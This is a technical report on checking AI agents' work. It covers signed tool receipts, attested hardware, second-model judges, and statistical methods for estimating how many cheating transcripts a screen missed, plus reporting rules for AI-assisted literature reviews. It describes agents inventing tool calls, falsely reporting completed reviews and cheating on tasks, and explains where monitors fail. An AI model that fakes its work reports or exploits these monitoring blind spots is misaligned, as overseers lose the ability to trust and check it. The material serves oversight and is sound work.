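In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the agent issues a signed receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model never has the secret signing key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen.

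Basu tested this on 1,800 synthetic responses, two-thirds of which contained inserted errors. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free responses. Real errors may be less clear-cut than the inserted ones.

The signature in Basu's design does not cover the number of results, although the checking program relies on that number. The same key creates and verifies the signatures, so the receipts protect against a model that makes things up but not against a company that holds the key. A tool that returns wrong data will still get a valid receipt.

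In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes to reduce reliance on the company by having the service that receives an agent's request sign a receipt with its own key and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. This would work well for requests to an outside service, but it would add less when an agent reads files on the company's own computers, because the company controls both sides of the exchange.

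Receipts can retain confidential text from the sources, so *Actions with Receipts* (2026) recommends limiting who can see them and how long they are kept. The paper also reports separately whether the records are intact and whether they support the agent's claims. This distinction is useful because an intact record can be irrelevant to the claim attached to it.

**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in an isolated area with encrypted memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to interfere. The hardware then signs a statement of what it ran. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use this to test a model when its developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test, and neither sees the other's material. The signed statement ties hashes of the model, the test code and the test data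 to the result.

The same method could show that a particular model screened a particular set of transcripts and produced the published labels, but not that the set was complete or the labels correct. It also requires trusting the hardware's maker, which for this prototype was Amazon's cloud business.

Cost was a serious obstacle for the prototype. It ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the same model at higher precision on an unprotected graphics processor. It was also about a hundred times slower. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with similar protection to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times that of ordinary use.

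### Why a second model is a weak witness

A second model that sees only the agent's report cannot confirm that the agent did the work, because all of its evidence was written by the agent. It can notice contradictions, vague wording or an admitted gap, but a false claim of a complete review can use the same words as a true one.

Shin had nine people read agents' responses without the tool logs. They identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the instructions. Models that also lacked the logs recovered only 40% of what the logs showed, and the best model recovered 60%.

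Shin also argues from the data processing inequality. If *B* is what the agent did, *Y* is its report, and *V* is a verdict based only on the report, then *I*(*B*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*B*; *Y*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The verdict therefore cannot contain more information about the agent's behaviour than the report does. This sets only an upper limit, so it does not by itself establish Shin's conclusion that nobody can detect the behaviour from text alone. Some reports are informative, such as an admission that 113 proofs went unread. The argument is strongest when false reports look just like true ones.

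A second model is much more useful when it has independent evidence, such as the list of unopened files that Smyth and colleagues gave their judge. Letting the second model read the original files helps too, although two models that read the same excerpts may make the same mistakes.

### What each method establishes

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the trace | How much of each item reached the model | Whether the model understood it |
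| Quotation matching | The quoted words occur in the source | Whether the agent read the rest, and whether the words support the finding |
| Planted items | How often the process finds faults of the planted kind | How often it finds real faults |
| Questions on random passages | The agent had the text or good notes on it when it answered | Whether it judged the text correctly |
| Re-reading by a person | How often the model and an independent reader agree on real items | Cases outside the sample, and the reader's own errors |
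| Append-only log with outside copies of the hashes | Nobody has changed the entries since the last outside copy | Whether the entries were true and complete |
| Signed tool results | The holder of the key recorded that call and result | Whether the tool was right and the key holder honest |
| Attested hardware | A given program and model processed given data and produced the result | Whether the data were complete and the result correct |
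| Second model with only the report | The report contradicts itself or admits a gap | Whether the agent did what it reported |

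## How many cases did the screen miss?

Without a random sample of the unflagged items, reviewers can conclude almost nothing about how many cases the screen missed. In the invented review, people confirmed cheating in 180 of the 240 transcripts that the screen flagged. These counts are consistent with any recall from 1.9% (180 ÷ 9,540), if all 9,360 unflagged transcripts contain cheating, to 100%, if none do.

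Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that this problem affects any screen whose rejects nobody examines. Checking the flagged items sets only a lower limit on recall, however many items there are and even if several models agree. Reviewers must either make assumptions about the models or judge some of the items the models passed over.

### If the sample contains no cases

Suppose people read 300 of the unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find no cheating. Elusion could still be above zero. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contains cheating, the chance that a random one is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are clean is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. By convention, reviewers rule out any *p* that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The upper limit is therefore the value that solves

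(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so 300*p* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/300, or 1% (the exact solution is 0.99%). In general, if a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

One per cent of 9,360 is about 94, so the screen may have missed up to 94 cases, and its recall may be as low as 180 ÷ 274, or 66%. A report that people "read 300 unflagged transcripts and found no cheating" therefore supports only the claim that the screen caught at least about two-thirds of the cases, not that it caught nearly all of them.

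The table applies the same calculation to other sample sizes, assuming each time that people find no cheating.

| Unflagged transcripts read | Upper limit on elusion | Cases possibly missed | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 281 | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 94 | 66% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 47 | 79% |
| 1,400 | 0.21% | 20 | 90% |

To claim a recall of 90%, the reviewers have to show that the screen missed no more than 20 cases, since 180 ÷ 200 is 90%. Twenty cases are 0.21% of the unflagged transcripts, and 3/*n* equals 0.21% when *n* is about 1,400. About 1,250 would be enough if they account for reading a large part of a limited pile.

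A screen that missed only nine cases would have a recall of 95%, but there is only about a 23% chance that a random sample of 1,400 transcripts would include none of the nine. If the sample included one, reviewers would need to read about 2,200 transcripts instead of 1,400, by the simple calculation. Reviewers who want to claim 90% recall should therefore expect to read more than the minimum.

### If the sample contains three cases

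Suppose instead that three of the 300 transcripts contain cheating. The best estimate of elusion is now 1%, which means about 94 missed cases and a recall of 66%. The exact 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At the lower limit, a sample would contain three or more cases only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The screen therefore missed between about 19 and 271 cases, and its recall is between 40% and 90%, so it may have missed more cases than it found.

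Larger samples narrow the range slowly. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among people who review documents for court cases on samples of 2,399, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. But two percentage points of 9,360 transcripts is 187, more than all the cases the screen found. If people read 2,399 unflagged transcripts and found 24 cases, again 1%, recall would still lie between about 56% and 75%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) also warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of recall.

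None of these estimates covers the 400 runs for which the reviewers have no transcript. Missing material needs its own test, such as the one METR and Redwood Research ran on the Hugging Face transcripts.

### Why low elusion can go with low recall

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research papers, includes an elusion sample. A second reader re-screened 122 of the 591 excluded papers and found seven that should have been included. The sample took at least two papers from each of 41 categories of exclusion, so small categories were over-represented. After correcting for that, the study estimates elusion at 4.5%, with an interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. About 21 more eligible papers probably remain among the 469 that nobody re-read.

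That elusion is more than four times the 1% in the invented review, yet the study's screening recall is 98.6% and the invented screen's is 66%. The study's recall is higher because it missed only 21 papers and kept 1,522, whereas the invented screen missed 94 cases and found 180.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that connects the two measures. In this report's terms, it is

elusion = prevalence × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − share flagged),

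where prevalence is the share of all screened items that are real cases. With three cases in the sample, the estimated prevalence is 274 ÷ 9,600, or 2.85%, and the formula gives 2.85% × 34.2% ÷ 97.5%, or 1.0%. If cheating were ten times rarer and the screen missed the same share of it, elusion would fall to about 0.1% although the screen was no better. A developer therefore can't show that its screen beats another just by reporting lower elusion on a different set of transcripts.

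Some researchers confuse elusion with the false negative rate. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), people read 361 posts that a model had not flagged as disclosing personal information, and found six that did. The paper calls the resulting 1.7% a "false negative rate", but it is the elusion. The false negative rate is normally the share of real cases that a screen misses, or 1 − recall. In the invented review, elusion is 1% and the false negative rate is 34%, so a reader who mistook the first for the second would think the screen far better than it is.

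### Reading some unflagged items more than others

A random sample of transcripts contains few cases of a rare behaviour, so reviewers often sample flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Even so, the researchers struggled to reach their target of 100 verified cases, and their recall estimates had wide intervals.

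Anyone who samples this way has to weight the results by group size. Suppose people read 25 flagged transcripts from the invented review and confirm 19 cases, then read 25 unflagged ones and find one case. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents about 10 in the review, and each unflagged one represents about 374. The weighted estimate is therefore 182 cases caught and 374 missed, a recall of 33%. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 19 of 20 cases caught, or 95%.

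Reviewers can also divide the unflagged transcripts into groups. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling rare but critical kinds of transcript at a higher rate. Suppose the screening model rated 860 of the 9,360 unflagged transcripts as slightly suspicious and the other 8,500 as not suspicious. If people read 150 from each group, they would probably find more cases than in a random sample of 300. But if the 150 from the larger group were all clean, the upper limit for that group would be 2%, or 170 missed cases. Getting a low limit on the total therefore still requires reading many transcripts from that group.

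### Correcting a rate for the screen's known errors

Once reviewers have measured a screen's errors, they may want to use the screen on new transcripts without sampling each batch again. The usual method is the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model-graded evaluations. The formula needs the screen's *sensitivity*, which is another name for recall, and its *specificity*, which is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged.

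*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula from the two ways an item can get flagged. If θ is the true rate of cases, the screen correctly flags a share sensitivity × θ of all items and wrongly flags a share (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ). The flagged rate *p* is the sum of these. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

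Suppose the reviewers run the same screen on 5,000 new transcripts and it flags 100, or 2%. They estimate its sensitivity at 66% from the first batch. In that batch it wrongly flagged 60 of roughly 9,326 non-cases, so its specificity is 99.36%. The formula gives a true rate of 2.1%, or about 104 cases. The flagged count of 100 is close to this only by coincidence, because about 31 false alarms nearly cancel about 36 misses.

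The estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If sensitivity could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, as in the first batch, the number of cases could range from 172 down to 76. Specificity matters even more when the behaviour is rare. Lowering it by one percentage point would reduce the estimate from 104 to about 28, because most of the 100 flags would then be false alarms.

Small sets of human labels can't measure specificity this precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether two comments made the same point. The model's specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, so the paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. With that specificity, the flagged rate of 2.5% in the invented review would also be corrected to zero, although people had confirmed 180 cases. The problem is even clearer in *Do LLM Recommenders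 Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where the specificity for one set of films rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Such a screen barely separates cases from non-cases, so its flagged rate contains little information about the true rate.

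Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that took orders for a coffee brand. An automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. By the rule of three, the check's recall for such defects could be at most about 13%. But with no flags to correct, the formula cannot distinguish a batch with few defects from one with many.

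The model behind this check had detected many of the defects. It wrote notes about possible bugs in 125 of the 220 conversations in one set, but none of the notes made a conversation fail, because the developers had connected the check only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Testing the model on labelled examples might not have exposed this fault, but reading an elusion sample (a random sample of the passed conversations) would have. An elusion sample tests the whole procedure, including the software that turns the model's answer into the final label.

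Reusing error rates also assumes that they stay the same. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) checked this for a model that labelled how research papers describe AI. The model's sensitivity was 75% for older papers and 76% for newer ones, and its specificity was 96% and 95%. The rates may be less stable in safety reviews, because a new agent may cheat in ways that the old one never tried. Most of the defects that the coffee study's quality check missed spanned several turns of a conversation, so the check's recall would drop further if such defects became more common.

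### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A related method, *prediction-powered inference*, measures the model's errors on a random sample and subtracts their average from the model's overall result. Suppose reviewers want to estimate the share of the 9,600 transcripts in which an agent showed some reluctance to do its task. The model labels 40% of all the transcripts as reluctant. People then label 500 drawn at random from the whole set and find reluctance in 35% of them, while the model had labelled 42% of the same 500 as reluctant. The model overstated the rate by 7 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 40 − 7 = 33%.

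Combining the model's labels with the 500 human labels gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the people and the model disagreed on 75 of the 500 transcripts, the margin of error is about 3.3 points. With the human labels alone it would be 4.2 points, and people would have to label about 780 transcripts to reach 3.3.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, also tested the model's labels without any correction. In every application it studied, the resulting interval did not include the true value. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the correction works even if the model is biased. Analysts can give the model's labels less weight if the labels are not very informative.

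A poor model can still make the estimate worse, because analysts have to choose that weight from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for normally distributed data the method beats human labels alone only if the correlation between human and model labels is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. This minimum is 0.06 with 300 labels and 0.24 with 20. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs.

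The human labels have to come from a random sample, or from a design in which the reviewers know each item's chance of selection. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a model rates every item and people rate some of them. The method relies on the reviewers having decided which items people would rate. Labels for the 240 flagged transcripts alone would not be enough.

An elusion sample already makes a similar correction. The model flagged 240 transcripts, people removed 60 false alarms, and the sample added an estimated 94 misses, so the total is 240 − 60 + 94 = 274. Prediction-powered inference is most useful for behaviour that is fairly common, or for averages such as the severity of an incident. It needs care with rare behaviour, because if all 300 unflagged transcripts in the sample are clean, the model and the people agree on every one and the usual calculation gives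 a margin of error of zero. The reviewers would still need the rule of three to set an upper limit on the rate of misses.

### Comparing two screens

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Reviewers can use this method, called *capture-recapture*, by treating two screens as two catches. If the screens work independently, reviewers can estimate the second screen's recall as the share of the first screen's cases that the second also finds.

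Suppose a second screen of the 9,600 transcripts finds 150 confirmed cases, including 120 of the 180 that the first screen found. The second screen found two-thirds of the first screen's cases, so its 150 cases should be two-thirds of the total, which would then be 225. Together the screens found 210, so both missed about 15. In general, *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*, where *N* is the estimated total, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each screen found, and *m* is the number both found. Only confirmed cases should count, since a false alarm from one screen would raise the estimate.

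*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a slightly adjusted version of this method on a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword filter flagged 49 markets and a filter based on meaning flagged 56, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 91, with an interval from 78 to 104. Together the filters flagged 75, so both probably missed about 16 more. The paper treats the estimate as a diagnostic, not a reliable total, because it is too low if the filters tend to miss the same markets.

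To see why, suppose the invented review really contains 274 cheating transcripts. In 49 of them, the forbidden action looks harmless unless the reader knows the task's rules. The software did not show those rules to either screen, so neither can find any of the 49. Among the other 225, the screens work independently and produce the counts above, so the formula still gives 225. The reviewers would believe that the first screen's recall was 80% when it was 66%.

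Milder versions of this problem are common, because some cases are easier to find than others and most screens find the easy ones. Running the same model twice is an extreme example. If each run found 180 cases and 175 were in both, the formula would give a total of 185. The two runs together found 185 cases, so the estimate of missed cases would be zero. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one model contained only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

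Chang and Zhang show that if the screens are independent or tend to find the same cases, the formula gives a minimum number of misses and therefore an upper limit on recall. In their hypothetical example, three AI reviewers screen 1,000 papers and nominate 200, of which experts accept 120. Each reviewer is the only one to nominate 30 of the accepted papers, each pair shares 6 that the third didn't nominate, and all three share 12. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first two each found 30 that the other missed, and both found 6. All three therefore missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 acceptable papers. Recall is then at most 44%, but it could be as low as 13%.

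The formula instead overestimates the number of missed cases when the screens look for different kinds of cases. If one screen looked for copied answers and another for tampering with the scorer, they would have few cases in common even if each found nearly everything it looked for, and the estimate would be much too high.

People are often more useful as a second screen because they tend to miss different things. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions, some by people and some by models, on 316 eligible papers. All nine sets kept 84 papers. Seven papers were kept in only one set, each time by a person. The comparison can't show how many eligible papers all nine sets missed, because the researchers could confirm eligibility only for papers that at least one of the original workflows had let through.

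If reviewers have time to read more, they often learn more from a random sample than from another screen. In Chang and Zhang's example, a fourth reviewer similar to the first three would find at most 30 more acceptable papers. If experts instead read 192 of the 800 rejected papers at random, they would find at least 36 on average, assuming the reviewers tend to find the same papers. They would also know the number of misses to within 50 papers. The fourth reviewer might still take less work, because experts would read only its new nominations.

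### A sample from outside a search

Gringras and Salahshoor took a much larger sample in their audit of research papers that test language models. A keyword search of OpenAlex, a database of research, returned 112,303 records, and a model accepted 18,574 of them. To find out what the search had missed, they drew 9,815 records at random from 132,899 that were on two related topics, dated from 2023 onwards and outside their collection.

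Of the 9,815 sampled records, 436 were already in the collection because the researchers had expanded it in the meantime, which leaves 9,379 as the correct denominator. A model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged 336 of these eligible (3.58%, with an interval from 3.22% to 3.98%). At that rate, the full pool of 132,899 records would contain about 4,761 missed papers. The search had captured 7,138 eligible papers on the same topics and dates, so its recall was about 60%. If the pool contains the same proportion of records already in the collection as the sample did, the number missed drops to about 4,550 and recall rises to 61%.

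The interval accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled, not for the model's mistakes. Suppose the model correctly accepted 90% of eligible papers but also accepted 2% of ineligible ones. By the Rogan-Gladen formula, the true rate would be 1.8% and the number of missed papers about 2,400, half the published estimate. The concern is realistic, because when three models decided which of 150 papers to include, agreement beyond chance between each pair was 0.41 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the researchers' minimum of 0.65.

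The sample tested only the keyword search, not the model's later decisions. The model rejected 93,729 of the records that the search returned, and nobody checked a random sample of those. People checked only papers the model accepted, which can reveal false inclusions but not misses. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this and plan to sample the rejected papers in a later version. If the model were wrong about 1% of its rejections, it would have excluded about another 937 eligible papers.

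### When a screen is better than a small full reading

Despite these uncertainties, for rare events it would usually be a mistake to drop the screen and have people read a random sample in full. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts. A random sample of 300 transcripts has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of including at least one such event, so people would usually read all 300 and find none.

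Ten thousand transcripts would contain about ten of these events, and a screen with 80% recall would flag about eight of them. Even if only one flag in twenty were real, people would need to read only 160 transcripts to find those eight. A screen with only 10% recall would still have a 65% chance of flagging at least one of the ten. A mediocre screen can therefore be very good at discovering that something happens at all, and whether it happens is often the most urgent question in a safety review.

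If a behaviour is common, reading a random sample of transcripts may be enough, without a screen. For example, if an agent complains about its instructions in 10% of transcripts, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 with complaints, and reviewers can estimate the rate to within about 3.4 percentage points.

People in the invented review read 540 transcripts in total. If they had drawn all 540 at random from the 9,600, they would have found about 15 cases and estimated the total at between 150 and 440. With the screen and three cases in the elusion sample, they estimated it at between 200 and 450. The ranges are about equally wide, but with the screen the reviewers also have 183 confirmed cases to study, enough to see how the agent cheated and whether its methods changed over time.

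### When the human readers are wrong

Errors in the human verdicts affect all these estimates. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) reports that first-level reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant to a court case, and that the expert rejected 61% of the documents the first-level reviewers had accepted. Even an expert who judges the same documents twice doesn't choose quite the same ones. In earlier studies, the documents an expert selected both times made up only 60% to 81% of those selected at least once.

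Suppose the readers in the invented review recognise only 80% of the cheating in the transcripts they read. If this rate is the same for flagged and unflagged transcripts, they underestimate the number of cases, but their estimate of recall hardly changes because the counts of found and missed cases are too low by the same proportion. People probably read flagged transcripts more carefully, though, because they expect to find something. If they recognise every case in the flagged transcripts and only 80% in the unflagged sample, finding no cheating in a sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 116 missed cases instead of 94, and the lowest plausible recall drops from 66% to 61%. Mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts without telling the readers which is which removes this difference in care.

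False alarms by the readers can distort the estimate more. If they wrongly see cheating in 1% of clean transcripts, they will report about three cases in the sample of 300 even if the screen missed nothing, and the reviewers will estimate 94 misses that don't exist. A second person who independently judges every reported case would catch most of these errors, and judging three cases takes very little time. Checking for cheating that the first reader overlooked takes more work, because the second person has to read some of the transcripts that the first one called clean.

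## What must other professions report when software screens for them?

Medical researchers, lawyers and auditors have to sort more documents than they can read, and each profession has rules about what people must still check and report when software does part of the sorting. The rules for research reviews are mostly guidance, which journals can choose to enforce. Lawyers and auditors also have legal duties and can be penalized for neglecting them.

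### Counting each stage of a research review

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, using a method other researchers could repeat. The reviewers search databases, discard irrelevant results and read what remains. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that reviewers should report. PRISMA stands for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses. Almost 200 journals and review organisations endorsed the previous version, from 2009.

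Page and colleagues distinguish records, reports and studies. A *record* is the title or abstract of a document as it appears in a database. A *report* is the document itself, such as a journal article. A *study* is the research behind it, and one study can have several reports. Reviewers who have screened 1,000 records have therefore looked at 1,000 titles or abstracts rather than 1,000 full papers.

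The statement includes a template for a flow diagram that shows how many items reached each stage. The table gives the counts from one completed diagram, *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram for new systematic reviews*.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Records found in databases | 268 |
| Duplicate records removed | 54 |
| Records that automation tools marked as ineligible | 0 |
| Records removed for other reasons | 0 |
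| Records screened | 209 |
| Records excluded | 192 |
| Reports sought | 17 |
| Reports not retrieved | 0 |
| Reports assessed for eligibility | 17 |
| Reports excluded | 4 |

Removing 54 duplicates from 268 records leaves 214, but the reviewers reported screening 209. The other five may have been further duplicates, or somebody may have mistyped a number. Readers can find the discrepancy because the reviewers gave a separate count for each stage instead of writing only "we reviewed 268 records".

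The line for automation tools shows how many records software removed before anyone looked at them. If software also excludes records during screening, the reviewers should report the number excluded by people and the number excluded by software separately. The line for reports not retrieved separates papers the reviewers couldn't obtain from those they rejected. In the invented review of cheating, the 400 runs without transcripts would need a line like this.

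The diagram doesn't show who or what assessed the reports. "Reports assessed for eligibility" could mean that two people read each one or that a model did, so reviewers have to state which in their methods section. Readers who see only the abstract may never find out, because the PRISMA checklist for abstracts includes the sources searched and the number of studies included, but not who or what did the screening. The opening summary of the Hugging Face report left out the same information about its count of attackers.

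### Describing what the software did

Under PRISMA, reviewers should report how many people screened each record and each report, whether they worked independently, and what part any automation tools played. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* covers different uses of these tools separately, because each requires different disclosures.

Software that only reorders records can still exclude some. Suppose it ranks 10,000 records by likely relevance, and the reviewers read from the top until they have found nothing relevant in 500 consecutive records. If they stop after 3,000, nobody looks at the other 7,000. The reviewers should therefore report their stopping rule.

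Readers need to know when software rejects records without a person's involvement. Reviewers who trained the software themselves should report its version, how they trained it, the score below which it rejected a record, and how they tested it for missed studies.

A test for missed studies can be weak even when reviewers report it well. In one of the paper's model examples, researchers developed a database search from the titles and abstracts of five relevant studies they already knew. They then tested the search on those five and three others, and it found all eight. It was almost certain to find the first five, so only the other three tested it properly. Even if those three had been a random sample of all relevant studies, a search that finds only 37% of relevant studies would have had a 5% chance of finding all three. Readers can work this out because the researchers described the test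 in full.

PRISMA sets no minimum for recall or for the number of human readers. Page and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge how well reviewers conducted a review. Reviewers could let untested software reject 90% of their records and still follow PRISMA, provided they reported doing so.

A journal can require its authors to follow PRISMA, for instance by having them show where in the paper they reported each item. It is unclear how well such measures work. According to Page and colleagues, researchers had proposed 31 ways to make authors follow reporting guidelines but had evaluated only 11, mostly in observational studies with a high risk of bias.

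### A review in which models did most of the screening

*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026) reviews research on software that analyses students' comments about teaching. It follows a version of PRISMA for scoping reviews, which map the research on a topic instead of estimating an effect. Language models did most of the screening, and the paper discloses their role in unusual detail.

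| Stage | Number remaining | How the decision was made |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | 1,707 records | Two models judged records with abstracts; records without abstracts stayed in if they led to relevant work |
| Human check | 1,484 records | Eicher judged 303 records and removed 223 |
| Retrieval | 957 papers | The authors could not obtain the other 527 |
| Full-text screen | 429 papers | Two models agreed to include 424, and a person added 5 |
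| Removal of older versions | 421 studies | The authors merged different versions of the same study |

Eicher and da Silva write that two models are not equivalent to two independent human screeners, and that nobody reread every paper in full. In the two samples they describe, people judged the eligibility of at most 251 of the 957 papers, or 26%.

To test the full-text screen, Eicher judged 60 papers and found 38 eligible. The two models had agreed to include 33 of the 38 and exclude four, and they disagreed about one. These last five are the papers that a person added to the review. Nobody added papers from outside the 60, although the models probably made similar mistakes there.

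If the models did as well on all 957 papers as on the 60 in the check, the 424 they agreed to include would be about 87% of the eligible papers. The total would then be about 490, and the review would be missing about 60 of them. This estimate is rough because the papers in the check started as a convenience pilot and were not a random sample.

The papers that Eicher and da Silva couldn't obtain may be a larger gap. About 45% of the papers they did obtain qualified. If the other 527 qualified at the same rate, the review is missing about 236 more. Eicher and da Silva compare the bibliographic details of the missing papers with those of the others, but they have no complete log of their attempts to obtain each one. A reader who saw only the models' accuracy would not know about this gap.

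For 21 papers, only one of the two models returned a final decision. A paper could enter the review only if both models agreed to include it or a person added it, so these 21 appear to have stayed out by default.

The human judgements were not very consistent either. Da Silva labelled some of the abstracts that Eicher had judged, and they agreed on 36 of the 51 records (71%) where both gave a clear verdict. After allowing for chance, their agreement was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. These records may have been harder than average, since they went to Eicher when the models disagreed or the case was unclear. The check shows how uncertain some decisions were, but Da Silva's labels did not change which studies the review included.

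The models also extracted information by answering 70 questions about each paper, including 32 added later. Two models answered each question separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The third model had to copy a passage from the paper to support any positive answer. In the papers that entered this stage, it decided 1,545 disputed labels, and the software changed 347 of its positive answers to negative because it had not copied a passage. This rule guards against invented findings, but it can also turn a correct positive answer into a false negative when the model fails to quote the evidence.

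Agreement between models on whether a paper contained a given kind of information was about 90%, which Eicher and da Silva present as a measure of consistency, not accuracy. People checked selected borderline cases using the extracted passages and did not go back through all the papers.

### Guidance on using AI in research reviews

Newer guidance deals with AI more directly. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng et al., 2025) gives the shared position of four organisations that publish systematic reviews or set standards for them: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. In it, they support a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis).

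Authors who publish with these organisations may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They should report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, but they generally don't have to report help with spelling or grammar. For each tool, they should give the name, version and date of use, explain what it did, and give evidence that it was suitable for their review. They should also disclose any financial interest in the tool and, where practical, publish its outputs and the instructions they gave it.

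Review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. Flemyng et al. call for human oversight, but they don't require a person to check every decision. They set no minimum recall and no penalty for failing to report. The obligation is therefore a condition of publishing with these organisations, and their editors have to decide whether an author has met it.

Flemyng et al. point out that human screeners also make errors. They put the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study at 13% when one person screens abstracts alone, and they suggest that AI could reduce this risk as a second reviewer. Models should therefore not be compared with a perfect reader. The 13% figure is not directly comparable with the four of 38 eligible papers that both of Eicher and da Silva's models rejected, because those models had the full text.

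In *ARISMA*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) propose stricter rules. They distinguish between AI that helps with a task (such as ranking records), makes a judgement (such as rejecting a paper) or writes text. The more a task can affect the conclusions, the more testing and human supervision they require.

Reviewers should compare a model's decisions with human decisions on a pilot set before the model screens abstracts for the review itself. The set should include known relevant papers, likely rejects and borderline cases. Depending on the results and the importance of the review, the model may then rank records, recommend exclusions for people to check, or act as a second reviewer. In reviews meant to support formal guidelines, it should not exclude papers on its own unless the team has evidence from the same field and justifies the choice.

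For papers read in full, people must approve every final exclusion and check every number used in a combined result against its source. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a test in which models extracted means and standard deviations from clinical trials with an accuracy as low as 24% to 56%, depending on the model and the variable. A review's conclusions depend directly on such statistics, so checking only a sample would leave too many errors.

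A model has to pass its test again if the reviewers change its instructions, the definition of an eligible paper or the model itself. The same applies if the material changes substantially, or if the model starts to miss papers the reviewers know are relevant. Moghaddam and Alipour also want reviewers to log serious errors and date every change of method. Without these records, a reader might see the accuracy of the final instructions and assume it applied to everything the model screened.

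Under these rules, Eicher and da Silva would have had to check much more, because models rejected most of the excluded papers without a person approving each decision. Their disclosure was good even though their verification was limited. They ran their searches in July 2026, before *ARISMA* appeared in August, so they had no reason to follow it.

*ARISMA* is a proposal by two researchers. They consulted 21 specialists to find omissions and make the guidance clearer, but they did not test whether reviewers who follow it miss fewer studies. Their table of required tests gives no minimum size for the pilot set. If a model finds every one of 20 randomly chosen relevant papers, its recall could still be as low as 86%. To show that recall is at least 95%, reviewers would need about 60 such papers and no misses.

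Reviewers also need to define the error rates they report. Moghaddam and Alipour describe a review of opioid policies in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles. The estimated "false-exclusion rate" was zero, with an upper limit of 5%, but they don't explain whether this is the elusion (the share of excluded articles that were relevant) or the share of relevant articles that the model missed. If it is the elusion, the model could have missed more than 2,000 relevant articles, more than the 1,738 it left for people to assess.

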